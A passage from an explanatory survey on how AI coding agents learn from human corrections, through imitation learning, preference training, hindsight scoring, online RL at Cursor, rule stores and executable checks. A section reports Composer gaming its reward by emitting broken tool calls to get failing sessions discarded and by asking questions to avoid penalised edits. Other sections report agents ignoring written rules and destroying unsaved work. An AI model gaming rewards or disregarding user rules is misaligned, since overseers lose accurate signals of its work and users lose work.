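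Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in the student's own sessions. With plain imitation, the difference shrank at first, then grew as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed low. A small model probably can't copy a much larger one exactly, which may be why the theoretical equality doesn't hold here.

### When the person decides to take over

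DAgger requires an answer from the expert at every step, which is easy for a program but slow for a person, and unnatural on some tasks. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem for driving. A person who turns a steering wheel while the learner controls the car gets no feedback from the road, and so can't judge how far to turn. If control switches back and forth at random, the steering seems to lag, and people start to overcorrect.

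In the human-gated version, the learner drives until the person sees it heading for trouble. The person takes the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the driving under human control goes into the training data, so the learner trains on examples of getting out of the kind of trouble it gets into.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 recorded human actions and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds, when the learner did more of the driving. In a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy from behavioural cloning left the road six times and had one collision, while the DAgger policy left the road once and had one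 collision. The human-gated policy did neither, though Kelly and colleagues caution that there were too few test drives for statistical significance. In the last round of human-gated training, the human supplied fewer corrections than planned because the learner seldom needed help.

The timing of a takeover is also informative. Kelly and colleagues trained a group of neural networks and used the disagreement among them as a measure of doubt. They recorded the doubt whenever the person stepped in, and averaged the most recent quarter of these values to set a warning threshold. The trained policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from a situation above the threshold as when it started below it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, also found timing useful when people push a robot arm off its course. Knowing when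 the push began helped the robot infer early on where the person wanted the arm to go, but added little to learning the precise constraints of the task.

Human gating suits coding agents less well. Kelly and colleagues rule it out for tasks where the expert can't quickly spot trouble and react, and a developer who comes back to a session after an hour can't do that. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) adds that many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later, when a command returns its result or the task fails.

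When the expert is a program, it can take over at any point. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model begins a task and a stronger model takes over at a random turn. This covers many of the situations the student gets into, but the method loses DAgger's guarantee because the turns after the takeover follow the stronger model's path rather than the student's. Random takeovers also don't record a person's judgment about when to step in, as human takeovers do.

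### Three ways to turn a correction into an update

Most users of language models edit an answer, complain about it or leave, but never supply the right action. Developers have to turn those responses into changes to the weights. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Common training methods differ in which tokens they make more or less probable.

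*Fine-tuning on the corrected output* raises the probability of every token in that output. If the developer deletes three scripts and someone turns the session, including the deletion, into a training example, the model learns to imitate everything from the variable names to the deletion, and nothing in the example marks the deletion as the correction.

*Preference pairs* keep the original next to the corrected version. A widely used method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

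$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the corrected answer and $y^-$ the original. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model responds to the pair. Training widens the gap between the two answers relative to where it started. If the two sessions are identical up to the clean-up, all the shared steps cancel in the subtraction, and only what comes after the first difference affects the weights. This puts the lesson roughly where the developer intended it.

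*Reinforcement learning from user reactions* needs no corrected version at all. The model produces an answer, software converts the user's reaction into a reward $R$, and the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right],$$

in which $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. A positive reward makes the whole answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less so. Every token gets the same reward, including the many that had nothing to do with the user's reaction.

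### What users' words add

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), a method that builds preference pairs from ordinary conversations. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and a language model classified the user messages. In 26.51% of these messages, the user tried the same request again with some feedback, such as "i said 2000 + word". After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83.15%. Explicit praise made up 1.25%. The feedback class also includes follow-up questions that extend the original one, so the share of strict corrections is lower.

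For each message with feedback, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, revised the original answer using that feedback. The researchers paired each revision with the original, discarded revisions that a separate reward model (a program trained to score answers) rated below the original, and applied further quality filters. They also had a model summarise each user's history as a short description of their preferences, or persona, and included this persona in the prompt during training.

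For requests without feedback, a variant of the method generated 64 answers, scored them with a reward model that was given the persona, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

Each method had a control that left out the user's contribution. One control rewrote answers without the feedback or the earlier answer, and the other scored answers without the persona. To test the models, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 judged whether the user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original one. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure general answer quality, without reference to any particular user.

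| Training of the Llama model | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Training on the guided rewrites gained 19.5 points on the held-out conversations, but the control gained 13.8 without any feedback, so the users' feedback accounts for about 5.7 points. The feedback made almost no difference on the general tests. Much of the improvement seems to come from training on filtered pairs of any kind, and the feedback helps mainly with what these particular users wanted.

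With the persona in the prompt, removing the filter cut the gain on the held-out conversations from 23.4 points to 2.5, because real feedback is noisy. Jin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did worse than training on pairs, and that feedback from 1,268 users improved the model more than the same amount from ten users. Ten human evaluators preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons.

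To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with answers that Llama generated from the surrounding context. But the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, so some of their complaints probably don't fit the new ones. This mismatch may be one reason the filter mattered so much.

A separate experiment on mathematics used 10,000 faulty solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. A simulated user told the model only where the error was, as in "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and the model rewrote its solution. Average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8% on four reasoning tests, two of which went beyond mathematics. Jin and colleagues report no control without this hint, so it is hard to tell how much the hint contributed.

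### Scoring an answer in hindsight

A user's complaint can also serve as a training signal without anyone writing a better answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) starts from the observation that a model can often use knowledge it already has to fix its answer after reading a complaint. The paper's method trains the model to respond from the start as it would after reading the complaint.

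In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The training program now gives the same model the original question together with the objection, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one token by token and computes how probable each token would have been with the objection in view. The score for token $y_i$ is

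$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability without the objection and $q_i$ its probability with the objection in view.

Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.90 and gives it 0.95 with the objection in its context. The score is $\log(0.95/0.90)$, or about +0.05, so the update barely changes the probability of "YES". The comma after it originally had a probability of 0.60, but this falls to 0.03 because, with the objection in context, the model would almost certainly have stopped after "YES". The comma's score is $\log(0.03/0.60)$, or about −3, so the update makes it much less probable, and most of the lost probability goes to ending the answer. The word "water" might drop only from 0.50 to 0.40, for a score of −0.22, because the model has already written the comma and has to continue somehow.

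These scores replace the single reward $R$ in the reinforcement learning formula, so each token gets its own score. The method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself under better conditions. On average, the update pulls the model's original probabilities towards those it has in hindsight.

The scores also showed which words a complaint applied to. After a request to make an email more formal, "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received strongly negative scores. When the user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27\*4?", nearly all the scores were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the change of subject.

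Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, this procedure maximises the reward the user has in mind. One assumption is that the model treats the follow-up as a Bayesian would treat evidence. If it did so literally, a complaint would reinforce the behaviour the user objected to. People write "I said YES or NO only" after long answers, so a Bayesian who read the message would infer that the answer had been long. The method seems to work because the prompt presents the message as guidance, and the theory is better read as an analogy.

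The main experiment used 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected for signs of feedback, which yielded about 50,000 answers with follow-ups. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. It handled 85.0% of prompts correctly in IFEval, a test of instruction-following, up from 83.9%, and its scores in mathematics, coding, creative writing and general knowledge improved slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained around one point on AlpacaEval.

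Most of these gains are small, but the training data were far from ideal. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the Qwen and Olmo models learned from other models' mistakes rather than their own. When trained on a random sample of conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7%, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged answers themselves lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. This drop confirms that the follow-ups mattered, but it isn't a fair test of fine-tuning on corrections, since many of the logged answers were the ones users had complained about.

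On-policy data produced much larger effects. In a second set of experiments, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user, who commented on each one. The user wanted summaries that were concise, casual and easy for beginners. After 50 comments, a judge preferred the trained model to the original in more than 85% of cases, and after 200 comments, in more than 95%. Each update used 16 comments, so 50 comments changed the weights about three times. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 comments, the model adapted to them. In another run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another and largely kept the earlier ones.

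A language model played the user in these runs and commented only on the chosen preferences. Real users are less consistent and less patient. Style is also easy to teach, because the model can already write in every style the user might want. A version with the user's preferences written into its prompt did about as well without training.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains on the reactions of its paying users. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the developer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

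$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. A model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle takes about five hours:

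1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, across billions of tokens of real work.
2. Software converts these responses into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of automatic tests, including the company's own benchmark, to catch regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one, and the next cycle begins.

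The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. The formula for reinforcement learning is correct only for answers the current model produced, and training on older data can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor also wants real users because simulated ones are inaccurate. Jackson and colleagues say that a developer's computer is much easier to simulate than the developer.

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. With the training, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two changes are modest for a process that uses billions of tokens per cycle, though at Cursor's scale even a small improvement affects a lot of work. Cursor has since moved on to Composer 2 and then Composer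 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that both are based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot.

### Two ways the model gamed the reward

Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. An agent calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and it sometimes writes a call that the tool can't process. Cursor at first discarded sessions with such broken calls, and Composer learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4. A broken call removes the session from the data, which is effectively a reward of 0. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping sessions with broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

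In the other case, Composer learned to respond to risky requests with a clarifying question instead of an edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were presumably useful, since a developer with an ambiguous request would rather answer a question than undo a wrong edit. But the reward did not limit how often Composer asked, and without a change, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing.

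Tab's simplified reward gives a score of 0 for doing nothing, which is what Cursor wants because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the developer. But for an agent asked to do a job, doing nothing is a failure, and a reward that treats inaction as neutral encourages it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a greater risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with, because people who want to get work done will react badly. This is only partly convincing. If the reward had fully captured those reactions, neither trick would have raised it. A chart of editing rates revealed the problem with the questions. A developer could have pointed it out in one sentence, such as "Stop asking and make the change," but a system that reduces each reaction to a number would have lost most of that sentence's content.

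### Many weak signals or a few rich ones

Reactions like those Cursor collects are abundant because users accept or delete edits as part of their normal work, but each one is a weak signal. An accepted or rejected suggestion conveys at most one bit of information, and a session's reward has to cover thousands of tokens. Jackson and colleagues describe the resulting signal as noisy and report that progress requires large batches even with on-policy data.

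Explicit corrections are rare, but each one carries a lot of information. A reward-based loop would probably count "Delete your temporary files before you finish" as one dissatisfied follow-up, with the same weight as a complaint about a crash. Hindsight scoring would use the sentence to lower the probability of the step where the agent declared the work finished while the files were still there. With preference pairs, the sentence would be used to produce a second version of the session in which the agent cleans up the folder. The last two methods depend on how the model interprets the correction, so if it takes "temporary files" to include the developer's export, training will reinforce that mistake.

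The balance between the two kinds of signal may shift as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users currently respond to most edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. This would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished result.

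## Can a correction last without retraining?

A correction can outlast its session without any change to the model's weights if someone writes it down and software adds the text to the model's context in later sessions. A collection of these written lessons is a rule store. Many programmers already keep one by hand in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read when a session starts. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of open-source projects with such files, and rules about the agent's own behaviour in 79.3%.

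Adding "Delete your temporary files before you finish" to such a file takes little effort, but the agent may not follow the instruction.

### Access and compliance

*TellOnce* measured this using 32 transcripts of one person's work with coding agents, covering about two months of daily use and each around a million tokens long. It found 142 cases in which the agent had done something the user objected to. It turned 19 of these into held-out tasks, choosing recurring complaints and leaving out duplicates and tasks that made no sense outside the original conversation. The 19 tasks contained 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its debug files. The task descriptions didn't mention the user's preferences, so the agent could learn of them only from a store built from the other 123 cases.

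Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had to go on | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with an explicit scope, plus a checker | 70.1% |

One of the user's complaints was almost the same as our developer's: "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Mem0 stored this as a fact about the user's preferences. The plain rule was an instruction to remove temporary files before stopping. The scoped version also specified when the rule applied (whenever a task might create files) and what to inspect (the folder's final state).

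Even with every rule in the prompt, the agents failed 45% of the checks. The paper calls this the access–compliance gap. Irrelevant rules don't seem to be the cause, since removing them made no difference. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or even repeated the rule in its plan, but then didn't follow it or treated it as less important than finishing the task.

The exact percentages depend on one user's habits, and the focus on recurring complaints probably makes the agents look worse than they would on ordinary preferences. The last condition both reworded the rules and added a checker, so the 16-point gain over plain rules can't be credited to checking alone.

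Agents also ignore rules that they can't have misunderstood. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction, no function had the comment. With it, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 complied in 60% to 68% of functions, whether the file was 25 lines long or 500. The rule's position in the file had no detectable effect either, and neither did a contradictory instruction in a second file.

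The task mattered much more. Compliance was above 80% on two small tasks that usually needed a single function, and 45% on a task that involved reworking an existing sidebar. It also tended to fall as a session went on. When building an analytics dashboard, the agent marked 98% of the first three component functions it wrote, but only 14% of those after the fifteenth. McMillan noticed this trend during the analysis rather than predicting it, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. Still, the trend fits the failures in the transcripts, where the agent had the rule at the start but was no longer following it by the end.

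Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested whether agents followed written instructions in real projects. They turned the instructions into scripts and ran these on the agents' code changes. On average, agents complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. This split is partly an artefact, because more than a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change to test, so they could only be recorded as always or never followed.

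These three studies used very different methods, but all found that agents follow a written rule somewhat more than half the time. Newer models may do better. Opus 4.7 complied in 82% of functions in McMillan's study, though it ran on a newer version of Claude Code and sometimes asked a question instead of writing code.

### From a comment to a rule

*TellOnce* describes a system that tries to close the gap. It runs alongside a coding agent and handles each user message in a series of steps:

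1. *Detect.* A language model looks for signs of a reusable correction, and assumes there is one when in doubt.
2. *Decide whether it should persist.* "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires with the task. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule.
3. *Set the scope and exceptions.* The model reads the recent conversation to work out what words like "them" refer to, but it has to back every requirement with an exact quotation from the user. If the scope stays unclear, the system stores nothing.
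4. *Reconcile.* The system compares the correction with the existing rules and then keeps, revises, replaces or adds one. If the user has asked for short answers, "be detailed this time" leaves that rule alone, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.
5. *Retrieve.* With each new message, the system selects the rules that apply and shows them to the agent, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence.
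6. *Enforce.* Where it has a reliable check, the system tests whether the agent complied.

The team tested several of these steps separately. For the first three, they wrote 192 instructions, of which 120 were meant to become lasting rules. The system stored 113 of these, and two judges agreed that 105 kept the intended behaviour, scope and trigger. The system rejected all 48 instructions that were meant for a single task, and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. Those results came from one model, Gemma 4 31B. Claude Haiku 4.5 held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

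Reconciling corrections with existing rules was harder. On 16 real corrections, the system chose the right kind of update 15 times but applied the right update to the right rule only 13 times, mostly because several existing rules resembled each other. In a separate test with 47 stored rules, it retrieved 93.3% of the rules a task required, and that share fell as the store grew. If storage and retrieval errors are independent, about 82% of lasting corrections ($0.875 \times 0.933$) would be both stored accurately and retrieved when needed, though the agent would still have to follow them.

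### From a rule to a check

An executable check is a test that software runs during or after the work to detect or block a corrected behaviour. The system writes ordinary code only for very simple rules, such as a word limit. For most others, it writes a specification for a language model, setting out when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. A clear rule that the system can't check reliably remains as guidance for the agent, and an ambiguous rule stays inactive.

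Before activating a new check, the system tries it on three to nine invented cases, including some that comply with the rule, some that violate it and at least one to which the rule doesn't apply. A second model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if these labels match the expected answers and the check gets every case right. In a test with 31 rules, the system correctly declined to build checks for 19 because the available evidence couldn't show whether the agent had followed them. Eight of the other 12 got a check that passed its trial, so about a quarter of the rules had a working check and the rest depended on the agent following them without one.

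Checks can run before an action, after a file changes and before the agent delivers its answer. A check must run before a deletion to save the developer's half-finished export, because later checks can only report the loss. When a check fails, the agent has to revise its work, up to three times per user message, and it can appeal once if it has evidence that the verdict is wrong. If a check has incomplete evidence, its verdict is "unknown" and it blocks nothing.

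### Do stored corrections change later behaviour?

The team used two benchmarks for the main test. In ClawArena, an agent answers questions and edits files while the information available to it keeps changing. The team used only the travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. A language model played three users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions. During a learning phase, the simulated user could correct each answer once. The team then froze the rule store and ran the agents on new tasks with no further corrections.

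The next table compares the system with an agent that has no long-term memory and with PGMem, the best of the three competing methods at following preferences. The violation rate is the percentage of questions on which the agent's answer broke at least one applicable preference.

| Benchmark and model | Violations: no memory | Violations: PGMem | Violations: *TellOnce* | Task score: no memory | Task score: PGMem | Task score: *TellOnce* |
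|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 13.6 | 57.5 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 | 48.0 | 53.4 |

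Violations of users' preferences fell in all six settings, usually by more than half. But Haiku still broke a preference on more than two thirds of the ClawArena questions, and with Sol on MemoryArena the advantage over PGMem was smaller than the variation between users. Task scores were lower than with no memory in five of the six settings, by at most 1.6 points.

The team also ran the agents with the selected rules as plain text and no checks. The text alone reduced Luna's violations on ClawArena from 99.8% to 49.8%, and adding checks brought them down to 34.7%. Text therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement for Luna and just under half for Haiku. On MemoryArena, checking added only 0.7 to 2.7 points. Much of the benefit comes from a well-written rule, and checks seem to help most where agents tend to ignore the text.

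These results may somewhat overstate the system's performance. One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, extracted the rules, ran the checks and judged the violations, so the checker and the judge probably make some of the same mistakes. The simulated users were fairly realistic about when to complain. In a comparison with records from five real researchers, the simulator complained at 95% of the moments when the researcher had and stayed silent at 94% of the others, but it identified the preference behind the complaint in only 67% of cases. The system also makes many extra model calls, and the team did not give the other methods the same amount of computation.

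A further experiment used coding tasks from SWE-Together, where the feedback concerned completing the task rather than personal taste. The system learned from 60 tasks and was tested on 49 new ones. On first attempts, before any feedback, Luna's quality score was 38.2 with the stored corrections and 36.4 without them, while Sol's was 38.6 with them and 37.0 without. After a full conversation with the simulated user, Luna scored 58.2 with the corrections and 57.6 without them, and Sol scored 68.2 and 62.8. The first attempts are the better measure of what carried over, and they improved by less than two points. Some of that gain may come from the system's extra rounds of self-repair.

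### Sixty corrections in one prompt

A store can hold corrected examples instead of rules. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) accumulate such examples in a prompt. Their corrections come from a simulator, which acts like an ideal human corrector because it identifies the first illegal move in every attempt and what would have been legal.

In Kumar and Cohen's experiment, DeepSeek V3 solved puzzles such as finding a route through a maze, and wrote out every step, including the moves it considered possible. A program replayed the plan and stopped at the first illegal move. It then added the right answer for that step to the prompt, for example that only north and south were open from cell (3,4). In four of the five puzzles, it also corrected the first legal move that led away from the shortest solution. The program updated the prompt after every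 ten problems. After 60 problems, Kumar and Cohen froze the prompt and tested the model on 100 others.

| Puzzle | Legal plans, before and after | Plans that reach the goal, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms on an 8×8 grid | 40% → 89% | 33% → 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 20% → 40% | 16% → 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 21% → 63% | 17% → 49% |
| Sokoban with one box to push | 19% → 46% | 13% → 20% |
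| Stacking five blocks | 50% → 68% | 48% → 66% |

On the 8×8 grid, most of the improvement came within the first 30 to 60 problems. In the maze, success rose from 16% to 21% after 30 problems and was still 21% after 60. From the corrections, the model learned which moves were legal much better than it learned to plan ahead. In Sokoban, a legal push can leave the box stuck in a corner, and an example about a single move doesn't show that.

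The corrections were also compact. On the 8×8 grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections led to 89% success, while 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems led to 9%. Most steps in a complete solution are ones the model might have got right anyway.

The 100 test problems were less new than they sound, because all the maze problems had the same walls and differed only in where the route began and ended. A correction about one cell was therefore true in every problem. When Kumar and Cohen removed the map of the maze from the prompt, the corrections still raised the share of legal plans from 7% to 57%, presumably because they supplied pieces of the missing map. This is more like an agent learning the quirks of one software project than learning a habit it can use anywhere.

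Human correctors make mistakes, so Kumar and Cohen also tested wrong corrections. They randomly altered some of the answers by adding an illegal move, removing a legal one or swapping one for another. The model in this test was Claude Haiku 4.5, again in the maze:

| Source of the corrections | Legal plans |
|---|---|
| Simulator, all correct | 57% |
| Simulator, 10% altered | 51% |
| Simulator, 20% altered | 47% |
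| Simulator, 50% altered | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% |

With an ordinary prompt and no corrections, 26% of the same model's plans were legal, so even a set with half its corrections wrong probably helped a little. Random errors are a mild test, however, because they differ from one another, while a person who misunderstands a rule will make the same mistake in every correction.

Kumar and Cohen also wrote the corrections as plain English notes and added them to the ordinary prompt. The share of legal plans rose from 26% to 63%, so the method doesn't depend on a special format.

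### Weights, rules and checks compared

The strongest evidence for executable checks comes from *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), which turns project rules into programs that inspect an agent's code and block forbidden commands. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, 67.0% of the agent's final changes were free of violations when the rules were only in its prompt, compared with 88.3% when the checks were used. When a second language model reviewed the work and commented on it, the share was 50.3%. The checks didn't hinder bug fixing, since the agent fixed 57.3% of the bugs with them and 53.0% without, but tasks took about 29% longer on average.

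Sharma graded compliance with the same checks that had given the agent its feedback, which favours the checks. Human reviewers found that only 82.8% of a sample of reported violations were real. Some false alarms are deliberate, because Sharma reasons that a developer can override one but may never notice a missed violation. For example, if a project's rule is to use pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, the system blocks all rival tools everywhere, even if the rule's author had only one folder in mind.

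Many rules never become good checks. Voria and colleagues tried to write scripts only for instructions whose effects should be visible in an agent's files. This excluded instructions like "run the linter" (a program that looks for style errors), because the finished files don't show whether the agent did it. They succeeded for 62.9% of the instructions they tried, and 71.3% of a sample of those scripts tested what the instruction meant. This implies a faithful script for about 45% of the instructions they tried. The scripts' most common fault was treating an example in the instruction as the whole requirement. An agent makes a similar mistake when it reads "temporary files" as "those three scripts".

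| | Weights | Written rules | Executable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About five hours per cycle at Cursor, with reactions from many users | Usually available within the same session | Available once the check has passed its trial |
| Reversibility | Restore an older version, which also undoes other lessons, or train again | Edit or delete one rule | Switch off one check |
| Scope | Every user of the model, with effects that are hard to confine | One user or project if need be, but open to the agent's interpretation | Exactly what the test covers, and only behaviour that leaves evidence |
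| Reliability | No reminder needed, but no guarantee in any one case | Agents comply somewhat more than half the time | High for violations the check can recognise, at the price of false alarms |

Corrections written as text can also be moved to another model. Kumar and Cohen gave the maze corrections collected from DeepSeek V3's mistakes to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then produced 90% legal plans, compared with 40% for DeepSeek. They didn't test Sonnet on the same prompt without the corrections, so much of the difference may be due to the stronger model. But Sonnet could use the corrections unchanged, whereas a company that replaces a fine-tuned model has to train the new one.

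The developer with the leftover scripts can use more than one of the three. If the agent fails to clean up, it leaves a few stray files, so a written rule is probably enough. If it deletes the export, the work is lost, which justifies a check before every deletion, even though the check sometimes blocks a harmless one.

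## Which failures should people correct, and how much effort does it take?

Teams don't have time to write a rule or a check for every failure. In theory, a perfect teacher can teach some rules with one or two examples, but a team still has to decide which rules to teach and find the failures that show they are needed. Which failures to correct depends mainly on how unevenly failures are spread across failure modes and on what share of a mode's failures one correction eliminates.

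### Coverage in an invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. A team's coding agent has 100 failure modes, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The most common mode therefore occurs twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. The mode with rank $i$ accounts for a share

$$p_i = \frac{1/i}{H_{100}}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

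of all failures. Since $H_{100}$ is about 5.187, the most common mode makes up 19.3% of failures, the tenth 1.9% and the last 0.2%.

If one correction removes a whole mode and the team corrects the $k$ most common ones, the coverage is

$$C_{\text{chosen}}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i = \frac{H_k}{H_{100}}.$$

For ten corrections this is 2.929/5.187, or 56%.

A team that doesn't know the ranking might instead pick $k$ failures at random from its log and correct each one. A mode survives if none of the $k$ failures belongs to it, which has probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so the expected coverage is

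$$C_{\text{random}}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Ten random failures give 35%. On average they come from only eight different modes, because the common ones turn up more than once, and some of the eight are too rare to matter much. (If each correction took effect before the next failure occurred, no mode could come up twice, and ten corrections would cover about 40%.)

Both formulas assume that a correction prevents every failure in its mode. The last column of the table instead assumes that each correction prevents only a tenth of those failures.

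| Corrections | Most common modes | Random failures | Most common modes, patches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 6% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 56% | 35% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 77% | 55% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% | 8.7% |

Ten well-chosen corrections cover slightly more than 30 random ones. But 50 well-chosen patches cover less than half as much as one correction that removes the most common mode. The benefit of choosing also depends on some modes being more common than others. If all 100 modes were equally common, ten corrections could cover at most 10%, whichever modes the team picked.

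### When a correction pays for itself

Suppose the same team sees 500 failures a month, each of which costs somebody ten minutes, and that a correction takes 30 minutes of human time in all. Correcting the mode with rank $i$ pays for itself within a month if

$$500 \times p_i \times 10 \ge 30, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{964}{i} \ge 30.$$

This holds down to the 32nd mode, and correcting the first 32 gives 78% coverage. The work takes 16 hours and saves about 65 of the 83 hours the team would otherwise lose that month. The first ten corrections provide most of the benefit, saving 47 hours for five hours of work. The other 22 take 11 hours and save 18.

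If each correction prevents only 10% of the failures in its mode, the saving falls to $96/i$ minutes, only the three most common modes are worth correcting, and coverage drops to 3.5%. Over a longer horizon of four months, a full correction of even the rarest mode would save at least as much time as it takes, provided that it needed no upkeep.

Ten minutes per failure is an average, and some failures do far more harm. Tang and colleagues had a model judge the damage in their 16,118 episodes of conflict between developers and coding agents. In 90.50% the cost was only effort or lost trust, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Just 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. (The model matched expert labels for severity only 64% of the time, so these counts are approximate.)

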